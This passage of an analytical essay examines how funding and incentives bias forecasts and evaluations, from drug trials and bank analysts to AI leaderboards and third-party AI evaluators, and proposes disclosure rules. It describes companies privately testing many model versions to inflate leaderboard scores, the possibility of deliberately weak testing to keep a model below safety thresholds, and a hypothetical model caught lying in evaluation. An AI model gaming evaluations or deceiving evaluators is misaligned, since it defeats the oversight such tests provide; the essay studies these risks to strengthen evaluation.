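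More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Both groups had some industry money, so this comparison doesn't show how often trials without it had favourable results. The most-cited trials may also be more likely than others to have been successful.

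Companies know their own drugs and may pay for large trials only when a drug is likely to work, which would explain part of the gap without bias. Cochrane's reviewers nevertheless concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, and their case is strong because the pattern recurs across so many trials. But nobody assigned sponsors to drugs at random, so the figure of 1.27 combines the effect of sponsorship with any difference in the drugs.

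### Analysts, rating agencies and railway planners

Researchers can use later share prices to check which analysts were right, a check that drug trials lack. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. The bank that manages such a sale, called the underwriter, hopes to manage the company's next sale too, and its analysts often recommend the shares afterwards. Michaely and Womack compared 112 "buy" recommendations from lead underwriters with 102 from other firms.

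In the year after a recommendation, the shares that underwriters recommended did 5.3 per cent worse on average than those of companies of similar size, while the shares that other firms recommended did 13.1 per cent better. The gap was still 15.5 percentage points after Michaely and Womack allowed for company size, timing and industry. The underwriters' timing was also suspicious. Their clients' shares had typically fallen in the 30 trading days before the recommendation, while the shares that other firms recommended had risen.

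The returns show that underwriters' recommendations were no better than other people's, even though an underwriter learns a lot about a company while preparing the sale. The underwriters' analysts were not simply less skilled, because the same banks usually gave better advice about other banks' clients than about their own. Michaely and Womack looked at 14 banks that had recommended both, and at 12 of them the recommendations of other banks' clients did better.

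But a bank may win a client because it honestly values the company more highly than its competitors do. Its analysts would then be too optimistic without any pressure from their employer. To find out which explanation was more likely, Michaely and Womack polled 26 finance professionals. Of these, 23 thought the bias was strategic, including ten of the 13 investment bankers. This is only opinion, although the bankers were answering against their own interest. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1992, is more direct evidence: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

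A bank may also want to please companies that aren't yet its clients, so Agrawal and Chen (2008) widened the question to include potential clients and other banking services, such as advice on mergers. AI evaluators can have the same conflict of interest with a company that might hire them next year.

Researchers could run a version of the 14-bank comparison on AI evaluators. Epoch AI, for example, has tested models from companies that pay it and from companies that don't. If it consistently scored clients' models higher than later independent tests did, but didn't do the same for other models, the contracts would be the likely cause. A handful of tests wouldn't be enough, since Michaely and Womack needed more than 200 recommendations to find a gap as large as theirs.

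Credit ratings before 2008 are the best-known example of judges paid by the party they judge, but they are weaker evidence that such payment changes results. Banks that created securities out of mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the agencies had a strong reason to be generous, because a bank could take its business elsewhere. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. But many investors risking their own money also misjudged the housing market, and the 83 per cent figure doesn't separate that mistake from the effect of the fees.

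Transport forecasts allow a natural comparison between railways and roads. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compares traffic in the first year of operation on 27 rail projects and 183 road projects in 14 countries with the forecasts that officials had when they decided to build them.

Excluding two unusual German projects, the rail forecasts were too high by 106 per cent on average, so a line forecast to carry 206 passengers carried about 100. With those projects included, the average is 65 per cent. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent, but they erred in both directions and were about 9 per cent too low on average. Ordinary uncertainty can explain the road errors, but it can hardly explain why more than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, or why they didn't improve in 30 years.

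Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail projects compete harder for public money than road projects, which rewards promoters who promise more passengers. In a larger set of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for errors in rail forecasts, but it was not a main one for roads. These explanations come from project managers and researchers after the event, so they may be wrong or self-serving. Some politicians also wanted people to travel by train for environmental reasons, which made it hard for planners to defend realistic forecasts. Sincere belief, as well as money, may have inflated the forecasts.

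Forecasts can also go badly wrong when no one has a stake in them. In Denmark, the error in road forecasts grew from 3 to 55 per cent in about a decade. Forecasters had treated the fall in traffic after the 1970s oil crises as a lasting trend, and kept using that assumption after traffic recovered. An AI forecaster who extrapolates from an unusually fast or slow year could make the same mistake.

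### The rewards of standing out

Forecasters can have an interest in being noticed as well as in a particular answer. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who all have the same information but publish different forecasts. Some of their customers follow a forecaster's record closely. Others check only occasionally and choose whoever did best last time, so a forecaster can win customers by being the only one to get a surprising year right.

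In an earlier version, which they wrote at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Laster and colleagues express the idea as a wage:

w = v − s(x₀ − x)² + bA(x)

Here v is basic pay, x is the forecast, x₀ is the actual outcome, and s is how heavily the employer penalises errors. A(x) is the value of the publicity and b is how much of it reaches the forecaster as a bonus. Publicity worth P goes to those who get the outcome right and is split equally among them. If n(x) people made the correct forecast, A(x) is P/n(x) for each of them and zero for everyone else. Before the outcome is known, a forecaster can therefore expect:

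E[w] = w* − s(μ − x)² + bP·f(x)/n(x)

The average outcome is μ, the probability of outcome x is f(x), and w* is basic pay minus the penalty for unavoidable error. The middle term gives forecasters a reason to forecast the average, while the last term gives them a reason to choose a number that is fairly likely but few others have chosen.

Suppose 12 economists agree that growth next year has a 50 per cent chance of being 2 per cent, and a 25 per cent chance each of being 1 or 3 per cent. Those who forecast correctly share publicity worth $160,000 equally, and each economist bears a penalty of $10,000 times the squared error of their forecast in percentage points. If all 12 forecast 2 per cent, each can expect about $6,700 from publicity. An economist who switches to 3 per cent has a one in four chance of getting the whole $160,000, which is worth $40,000 on average, or $30,000 after an expected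 extra penalty of $10,000. Others therefore switch too, until nobody can gain by changing.

| Growth forecast | Probability | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | If only publicity pays | If both pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2% | 50% | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 3% | 25% | 0 | 3 | 2 |

When both pay, each of the three forecasts earns $10,000 on top of w*. The four economists with the highest and lowest forecasts know that their expected squared error is three times that of the others. A newspaper reader would think the economists disagreed about the economy, though all 12 hold the same opinion. The average forecast is still 2 per cent, because the high and low forecasts balance out.

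Laster and colleagues checked the model against 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth made by 129 organisations from 1976 to 1995. They expected independent forecasters, such as small consultancies, to want publicity most, and industrial companies to want accuracy for their own planning. Independent forecasters differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, and industrial companies by 0.37. The type of employer explained about 10 per cent of the variation in these gaps. The average forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 forecasters with long records.

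The same data showed almost no sign that forecasters in any industry leaned towards predicting high or low growth. That is mildly reassuring, but the categories didn't separate firms that gain a lot from growth from those that gain little. Laster and colleagues cite a 1990 study of exchange-rate forecasts, where importers and exporters have opposite interests. In that study, Takatoshi Ito found that forecasts leaned towards the outcome that would help the forecaster's employer. Consultants may also deviate from the average because they are overconfident or use unusual methods, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.37 isn't purely a measure of publicity-seeking.

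The model needs some adjustment for AI because it assumes that forecasters are rewarded only when they turn out to be right, and nobody will know for years who is right about 2035. Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that fits long-range AI forecasts better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after a desktop card index. It holds that a journalist who wants an extreme opinion calls someone known for having one, whether or not that person has ever been right. The person then has a reason to hold the same extreme position year after year. Under this hypothesis, someone who predicts transformative AI next year and someone who rules it out this century could both be seeking press attention.

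Averaging many AI forecasts would reduce this problem but might not remove it. In the model, the average is reliable because when many economists' forecasts fall on one side, others can gain by forecasting on the other. If donors and conference organisers invite only people who expect fast progress, nobody gains by forecasting slow progress, and the average will be skewed towards fast progress.

### Twenty-seven private versions of a model

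The most detailed evidence on AI comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which examined two million votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a leaderboard that measures current models. On the usual scale for such leaderboards, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model with a 17-point lead wins about 52 per cent.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. From January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images.

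This is selective publication, as in the example of the 20 drug trials. Each score is based on a sample of votes, so it depends partly on luck, and the highest of several scores will usually be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

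The margin of error on the identical pair was about 20 points either way. With that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score on average roughly 20 points above its true level. Meta's versions presumably differed, so Meta could gain more by finding the one that voters liked most. How much more is unclear, because the paper describes its simulations inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

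Companies with many models on Arena also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 per cent. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test that resembles Arena, but helped little on other tasks. A model can therefore rise on the leaderboard without becoming much more capable, and a forecaster who relied on the leaderboard would overestimate progress.

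The researchers also had an interest, since several of them, including the lead authors, worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than its competitors' models. They disclose this, and they had co-authors at universities including Princeton and Stanford. Their experiment with identical models is also easy to repeat. Their interest is a better reason to check which complaints they chose to raise than to dismiss their measurements.

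Arena co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Arena argued that it invited every developer to submit models, and that one company running more tests didn't make the rules unfair to another. This defence is weaker if some developers don't know what they can ask for. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the private testing only when they asked Arena how it treated their model.

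Private testing distorts the published ranking less if Arena scores the chosen version again with new votes, because any advantage due to luck disappears as the votes accumulate. A version chosen because voters prefer it keeps its advantage, and users benefit if that is also the version they can download or buy. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena didn't guarantee that the tested and released versions were the same.

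The study shows that companies had an opportunity to improve their scores and that some used private testing heavily, but not that Arena wrote its rules to please them. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have grown gradually as Arena made concessions to large developers. A leaderboard needs the most popular models, so its staff could favour the biggest companies for years without anyone deciding to.

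### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had recently left, amid complaints that the company had become reluctant to publish research on harm that AI might do to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

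OpenAI disagreed with this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should address hard subjects, but that, as the leading developer of the technology, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work.

Both accounts could be accurate. A company may sincerely prefer research on solutions to research on problems, and its publications will then contain more good news than its researchers found. To measure the effect, an outsider would need a list of every study the team started and a way to judge whether the ones it dropped were weak or merely unwelcome. The dispute is about AI's effect on jobs and the economy, so it is only indirect evidence on OpenAI's forecasts of what its models will be able to do.

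These cases and the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 on FrontierMath provide little evidence. Cochrane's reviewers could draw on thousands of trials, but nobody has a comparable collection of AI forecasts that records the forecaster's ties, the date and the outcome. Many of the most important forecasts also cannot be checked yet. There is therefore no basis for a correction factor, such as reducing every company's score by a fifth.

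### Do AI companies change minds or hire believers?

A survey that reported AI timelines by employer would be useful, but it couldn't show whether the employer had influenced the answers, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company. Similarly, a bank that values a company highly is more likely to become its underwriter.

AI company employees can forecast earlier dates than other researchers even if their salaries haven't influenced them, because companies may hire more people who already expected AI soon. Suppose 100 researchers expect human-level AI in 2030 and another 100 expect it in 2045. If AI companies hire 40 from the first group and ten from the second, the average forecast is 2033 among company staff and 2039 among everyone else, although nobody has changed their mind.

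The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. If salaries and shares change people's forecasts, a government should look for forecasters without them. If companies merely attract optimists, it can keep asking company staff, who know things outsiders don't, as long as it also asks enough other people. In this example, a ministry that asked only company staff would be misled either way, because the average forecast of all 200 researchers is between 2037 and 2038.

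Researchers could follow the same forecasters over time to separate the effect of working at an AI company from the optimism people had before they joined. If forecasters move towards earlier dates after joining and back again after leaving, the job is probably affecting them. That wouldn't be conclusive evidence of bias, because new employees also see unreleased models and may have good reasons to change their forecasts. Reactions to disappointing public results would be better evidence. An employee who was already optimistic should react about as much as an equally optimistic outsider, while one protecting an interest would be slower to accept the result.

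In the publicly known cases, forecasts don't simply follow financial interests. Daniel Kokotajlo kept forecasting fast progress after he left OpenAI, which suggests that his job there didn't cause his views. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil defended late dates for advanced AI in the same month that they announced a company to automate work. But people who attract public attention are hardly representative, and both cases involve other interests, such as Kokotajlo's possible shares.

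The most reliable way to test whether interests change results is to change who pays and keep everything else the same, as economists have done with pollution auditors in India. For AI, a government could assign evaluators to companies by lottery, with the company paying some evaluators and a public fund paying the others. Neither optimism nor inside knowledge could then explain a consistent difference between the two groups' results.

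### Incentives that pull both ways

An AI company can want a high score on one test and a low score on another. Critics usually suspect companies of exaggerating, and a company that is raising money or launching a product does want high scores. But many companies have also set safety thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra protections or a delay. If a model scores just below a threshold, the company can release it without those measures, which gives it a reason to want a low score.

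An AI company can influence its models' test scores because they depend on how hard the testers try. OpenAI's o3, for example, used extra computing to get its highest score. A company might make every effort on a mathematics benchmark and much less on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. This would be easy to check if companies reported the effort behind both kinds of test. A large difference without a technical reason would suggest that the company's interests had influenced the testing.

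In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave a cautious estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. In a September post, it reported a steep rise in the share of that research led by its models. The two figures measure different things and can both be correct. Still, the estimate was modest in a report where a higher figure might have warranted more caution, and the post described rapid progress in work central to the company's business plan.

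A company's incentives to exaggerate its model's capabilities in the launch announcement and understate them in the safety report don't necessarily cancel out, because investors mostly read the announcement and regulators read the safety report. If the company does both, each audience gets a figure that is wrong in the company's favor.

Groups that warn about AI also have incentives. Forecasting that advanced capabilities will arrive soon, or reporting a frightening test result, brings them press coverage and makes their work look urgent to donors. Evaluators and government institutes that test for dangerous abilities would also find it harder to justify their budgets if models looked harmless for years. Any of these groups could bias its findings without inventing anything, simply by checking reassuring results more often than alarming ones.

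Sceptics can build careers on the opposite conclusion, and their books and lectures would lose their audience if progress were fast, so their reading of evidence deserves the same care. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses the Arena study to argue that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users. Singh and colleagues' finding that training on Arena data helped little with other tasks supports part of this claim. But they tested particular rules on one leaderboard, and their complaints about private testing and unequal access to data would apply equally if the models were improving quickly.

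A forecast that goes against its author's interest is therefore more informative than one that serves it, provided that readers have identified that interest correctly. When a company reports that its own model crossed a safety threshold, or a sceptic concedes that AI has passed a benchmark they thought was out of reach, the usual incentive can't explain the statement, but a less obvious motive might. A company can use an alarming result to advertise how powerful its model is, and a sceptic can concede one benchmark to make the rest of their argument look fair.

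## What should forecasters and evaluators disclose, and does disclosure help?

Readers can allow for a forecaster's or evaluator's interests only if they know what those interests are, and most evaluation reports contain little information about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on leading AI models by how fully they described the circumstances of the testing. A report got 2 points for describing a topic fully, 1 for describing it minimally and 0 for omitting it. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid.

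On selection and payment, three reports scored 1, all from AI companies describing their own models, and the other 17 scored 0. All seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI) scored 0, although the main argument for outside evaluators is their independence. These scores cover only the reports, which date from 2023 to early 2025, so they miss any funding details an evaluator disclosed elsewhere. They also measure candour rather than quality, so an evaluator could get full marks on the topic of review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

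### Nine things a reader needs to know

Each item in this list can reveal a problem that the other eight would miss.

| What to disclose | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Funders and amounts | How much of its budget an organisation could lose by upsetting one of them |
| Free computing and model access | Dependence that doesn't appear as a payment |
| Shareholdings | Who gains when a company's value rises, even if the company pays them nothing |
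| Past and pending employment | Loyalty to an old employer, or hopes of a new one |
| Who chose the question | Whether a sponsor influenced the work before anyone collected data |
| Who saw drafts | Who had a chance to argue for gentler wording |
| Who could veto or redact | Who could overrule the authors |
| Who holds the data | Who could train a model on the test, and who could check the result later |
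| Which results went unpublished | Whether the published results are typical |

A list of funders or clients that omits amounts, such as Epoch AI's client list, doesn't show which of them matter most. A list of payments is also incomplete without gifts in kind, such as the tokens that AI companies give METR.

Pending employment is the hardest item to publish, because people rarely want their employer, let alone the public, to know that they are looking for another job. An evaluator could ask staff to tell one trusted manager, who would move them to other work. It could then report, without naming anyone, how many people had changed projects for this reason.

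A company that reviews a draft report can influence it even without a veto. It might ask for 20 changes and get 15 of them because the authors are tired or want to stay on good terms. Readers can judge this influence only if the report states how many changes the company requested and how many the authors made. A veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it, since authors may leave out whatever they expect the company to remove.

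*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine the assessment. If the only complete record of a test is on the company's servers, the company can prevent anyone from re-examining the test, even after the results are published.

Unpublished results are the easiest disclosure to overlook, because nothing in the published work shows that they exist. A forecaster might extend a trend in 12 reasonable ways, get dates from 2028 to 2036, and publish only the 2028 version. That forecast would mislead readers even if every sentence in it were true and the forecaster had no funders, shares or sponsors to declare. Readers could discover the problem only if the forecaster also listed the other 11 dates.

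Some of these items don't apply to a forecaster who works alone from public data, since nobody else saw a draft or could veto it. The forecaster should say so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether an item doesn't apply or was left out.

### AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published *AEF-1* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025), a standard that sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. The forum recommends that evaluators and AI companies use these conditions when they draft contracts. The table draws on summaries of the standard from Adan and colleagues and *Frontier AI Auditing*, and pairs each condition with the problem it helps to prevent.

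| Subject | Minimum condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Evaluators can put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings | The company permits only questions that its model handles well |
| Computing | Enough for repeated and exploratory tests | Evaluators see something odd and can't investigate it |
| Time | Enough for a thorough assessment | The company releases the model before evaluators reach the difficult tests |
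| Freedom of analysis | Evaluators control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results | The company decides what counts as a finding |
| Methods | Evaluators are open about how they tested the model | Readers can't tell a hard test from an easy one |
| Payment | Payment doesn't depend on the results | The evaluator earns more by being lenient |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence | Readers mistake a dependent evaluator for an independent one |

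A company could use the conditions on either computing or time to limit what an evaluator finds. Suppose an evaluator holds 200 test conversations with a model and catches it lying in one, which might be a fluke. If the true rate is one in 200, another 2,000 conversations would produce about ten more lies, and the evaluator could then look for a pattern. If the company supplied only enough computing for the planned tests, the evaluator can report little more than a single strange conversation.

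Freedom to present the results is probably the hardest condition for an AI company to accept, because the evidence behind a finding may be a trade secret. Anthropic made this argument when it redacted METR's November 2026 study.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and, as Adan and colleagues point out, presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be assessed. They ask the prior question of whether an evaluator can get adequate access on its own terms and keep it. An evaluation could meet every condition in the table even if the evaluator feared it would lose access after a harsh report. Disclosing financial dependence helps readers notice this problem, as long as they also consider dependence on free access.

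Charles Foster, Michael Chen and Christopher Painter of METR and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI helped write AEF-1. They had an interest in what it required, because readers may judge their organisations by it. They know better than most how a company can obstruct a test, which is a good reason to involve them. But evaluators who write their own standard are unlikely to include a condition they can't meet. Adan and colleagues make the related criticism that organisations which already have the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting. A university in Nairobi, for example, might be unable to meet a condition that is easy for METR.

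### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and prohibition

Disclosure is the mildest of four ways to deal with a conflict of interest; the others are recusal, divestment and prohibition. An analyst has such a conflict if, for example, they own $80,000 of shares in an AI company whose new model their team is about to test.

An evaluator who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing can disclose them in the report, keep them and run the test. She can instead recuse herself, which lets her keep the shares while a colleague runs the test, or divest by selling the shares before she runs it. Under a prohibition, her employer would have barred her from owning the shares in the first place.

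Disclosure leaves the conflict in place and relies on readers to correct for it. Recusal, divestment and prohibition put the burden on the evaluator, which knows far more about the conflict than its readers do, but they also have larger drawbacks. Recusal requires a colleague with the same skills, which a team of six may not have. Divestment may be impossible at short notice if the company's shares don't trade publicly. A prohibition is the simplest rule to check, but it drives away people who already own shares, including many former employees of AI companies.

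*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any shares they hold. Many of the leading experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding all shareholders could leave too few people to do the work. The compromise is sensible if the lead auditor makes the important judgements, but weaker if a more junior auditor who owns shares chooses the tests and the lead auditor only signs the report.

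Indirect holdings are harder to regulate. For example, someone who owns a fund that tracks the whole stock market probably owns a little of several AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors disclose indirect conflicts but leaves the detailed rules for later. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its former employees should be less able to justify keeping theirs by saying that private shares are hard to sell.

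*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes several safeguards that are standard in finance and information security, including a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A statement in a report describes its authors' ties on one day, but a register that keeps old entries would show how those ties change. A journalist could use it to find out that an evaluator had joined a company four months after praising its safety work. The evaluator could not have disclosed that job in the original report if the offer came later.

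A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company it evaluates. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a wait in both directions. Without one, a researcher who has just left an AI company might judge former colleagues' work, or their own. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, the paper suggests that recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. It acknowledges that a lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor does the real work. To discourage this, it suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, and cites evidence from financial auditing that requiring signatures improves results.

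Limits on the other services an evaluator sells address a conflict that the test fee alone may not reveal. An evaluator might charge an AI company $100,000 for a test and $2 million for advice on correcting the problems it finds. The test fee could be fixed, disclosed and independent of the result, but the evaluator would still be reluctant to risk the larger fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends a strict boundary between auditing and work such as consulting.

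*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that evaluators avoid relying heavily on any single client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. These limits would be difficult to meet in AI because there are so few leading companies. An evaluator with five AI companies as equal clients and no other income gets 20 per cent from each. It would have to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere to bring each share down to 15 per cent, and half to reach 10 per cent. It could earn some of that from smaller AI companies, but extra consulting for the same five would increase its dependence on them. The paper accepts that a higher limit may be necessary.

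None of these measures stops an evaluator from growing too friendly with the people it evaluates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotation, in which new people take over after a set time. Disclosing that an evaluator has shared an office with a company's staff for three years informs readers but doesn't restore the evaluator's distance from the staff. Rotation can restore that distance, though the new team will need months to learn what the old one knew.

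An interest shared by the whole organisation needs a different remedy. Every employee of Epoch AI has a small interest in the value of its AI and semiconductor stocks, so no colleague could take over from a conflicted one. Epoch AI could sell the shares or let an outside manager make the investment decisions without telling it what it owns. An outside manager would prevent trading on inside knowledge, but if the manager kept the same strategy, Epoch AI would still know that its investments were likely to gain from fast AI progress. If Epoch AI keeps the shares, publishing their total value each year would let readers judge how much they matter.

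### A statement for an invented benchmark

The following statement covers all nine items for a benchmark report by the Calder Institute, an evaluator. The institute, the AI companies Northgate and Tarn, and the donor, the Ashdown Foundation, are all invented.

> Calder received $4 million last year. The Ashdown Foundation gave $3 million, Northgate paid $400,000 for this benchmark, and clients outside the AI industry paid $600,000. Northgate also gave Calder computing worth $600,000 at list prices, which it can withdraw with 30 days' notice. Ashdown owns Northgate shares but does not publish how many. One of the five authors worked at Northgate until March and owns shares in it worth between one and two years of her salary. She wrote test problems but did not score any models. A sixth researcher left the project after applying for a job at Tarn. The other authors own no shares in AI companies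 except through broad funds, and none has worked for an AI company or is seeking a job at one. Northgate asked for a benchmark of accounting work, and Calder chose the 400 problems and the scoring rule. Northgate has the answers to 300 problems. Only Calder has the other 100 problems and the complete record of every test. Northgate read a draft for seven days and requested four changes. Calder corrected two errors and refused to remove two comparisons with Tarn. Nobody else outside Calder saw the draft. Northgate could redact trade secrets, and removed one paragraph about computing costs, but it could not delay or block the report. Calder tested nine models and reports the results of eight. Northgate withdrew the ninth, an unreleased model of its own, after seeing the score, as the contract allowed.

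The statement discloses a flawed arrangement well. The worst flaw, revealed in its last paragraph, is that Northgate could withdraw a model after a disappointing result. Readers should therefore treat any good score for an unreleased Northgate model as one the company was willing to show. The statement doesn't reveal how low the ninth score was, but readers at least know that it exists.

Listing the computing separately also lets readers see Northgate's full contribution. Its fee is a modest-looking 10 per cent of Calder's cash income, but with the free computing included, Northgate provides $1 million of $4.6 million, or about 22 per cent. The division of the problems is more reassuring, because it gives Calder a holdout set of 100.

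Calder could instead have written that it was "grateful to Northgate for its support", which would also have been true, but readers would have learned none of this.

### When an adviser admits to a conflict

Full disclosure is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. In the best-known experiment on this question, disclosure made matters worse (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). Some participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and suggest a figure.

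The experimenters paid some advisers more when the guesser's estimate was accurate. They paid the rest more when the estimate was high, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate. They told only some of the guessers about this incentive. The averages below are rounded to the nearest dollar.

| How the adviser earned more | Adviser's suggestion | Guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess | $16 | $14 | $2 |
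| From a high guess, undisclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| From a high guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict were more sceptical, and the gap between the adviser's suggestion and their guess grew from $3 to $6. But advisers raised their suggestions by $4 when the conflict was disclosed, which more than cancelled out the extra scepticism. The guessers who knew about the conflict guessed higher and earned less than those who didn't, while their advisers earned more.

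Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discounting they expect from listeners, and they may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned the listener. The listeners made their mistake because they knew which way the advice was likely to lean but not how far, and a figure of $24 was hard to ignore once they had heard it.

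Readers of AI forecasts are in a similar position. If a forecaster discloses owning chip shares, readers have reason to think the forecast may be too early, but nobody can tell them whether to add six months or six years. The experiment is most relevant where the forecaster has a lot of discretion, such as when choosing a central date or wording a summary. It is less relevant to the score on a fixed benchmark, which the evaluator can't simply raise by a fifth.

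Professional evaluators also differ from the advisers in the experiment, who had no reputation to protect and whose listeners had no one else to ask. A critic with the same data may challenge an evaluator that exaggerates, and the evaluator will want people to believe its next report. These pressures are weakest for long-range forecasts.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, but were more likely to follow it, because rejecting it would have looked like accusing the adviser of being corrupt. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone else, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

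A government can easily create those conditions. Its officials could look up a forecaster's interests in a public register before a briefing, instead of hearing about them from the forecaster during it. They could also discuss the forecast after the forecaster has left, and consult a second analyst before acting on it.

Disclosure seems to help most when it changes advisers' choices before they give any advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, so that they could truthfully report having none, and their advice was less biased as a result. This effect could not appear in the experiment by Cain and colleagues because its advisers could not refuse the incentive.

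A duty to disclose should therefore apply to AI evaluators before they sign a contract. If Epoch AI had been required in 2024 to name every company that paid for a benchmark, it would have had a strong reason to reject a contract that stopped it from naming OpenAI. This duty would do less about ties an evaluator can't avoid, such as its need for access to unreleased models.

### Would readers dismiss good work?

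Some forecasters fear that readers will see a company's name and ignore everything else. Research on doctors partly supports this fear. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The trials varied in rigor, and the summaries named a drug company, a public agency or no funder.

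Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had funded the trial as when a public agency had. Some caution was reasonable, given Cochrane's findings on sponsored trials. But company funding reduced the doctors' trust in rigorous trials about as much as in careless ones. If readers treat AI evaluations the same way, an evaluator that takes company money will lose about as much credibility for careful work as for careless work.

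Disclosure made little difference to other readers. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned a medical journal's reviewers to see or not see authors' conflict statements. The two groups gave the papers similar ratings. These reviewers could judge the whole paper, while the doctors had only a summary, much like an official with a two-page briefing. This may partly explain the difference in results.

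More detailed disclosure should make readers less likely to dismiss work unfairly, because readers who see only a company's name have to guess how serious the conflict is. "Northgate paid 10 per cent of our income and could not block the report" is easier to judge than "funded by Northgate". Disclosing amounts also lets readers distinguish a $500 conference ticket from a $5 million contract.

The same disclosure rules should apply to everyone. If evaluators have to disclose their company contracts, but charities funded by AI shareholders and critics with books to sell don't have to disclose those interests, the evaluators are at a disadvantage, because readers may trust whoever has disclosed least. An evaluator can also damage its reputation by disclosing late, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, because people who discover a financial tie for themselves tend to assume that someone was hiding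 it.

Personal details need some protection. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators anonymise and combine information about their staff's backgrounds. A report could state that two of its eight authors own shares in the company, with each holding worth more than a year's salary, without naming them. It should still identify the lead author's interests, since the lead author has the most influence over the conclusions.

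### What can stay confidential

AI companies and evaluators have real secrets, but few concern conflicts of interest. Knowing an evaluator's fee wouldn't help a competitor build a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that details such as an audit's scope may often have to stay private, but argues that readers need to know who carried out an assessment, when, why and how. Current practice is poor by that standard. Most contracts between developers and evaluators are confidential, and some developers don't even name the evaluator. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, so at least some terms can safely be public.

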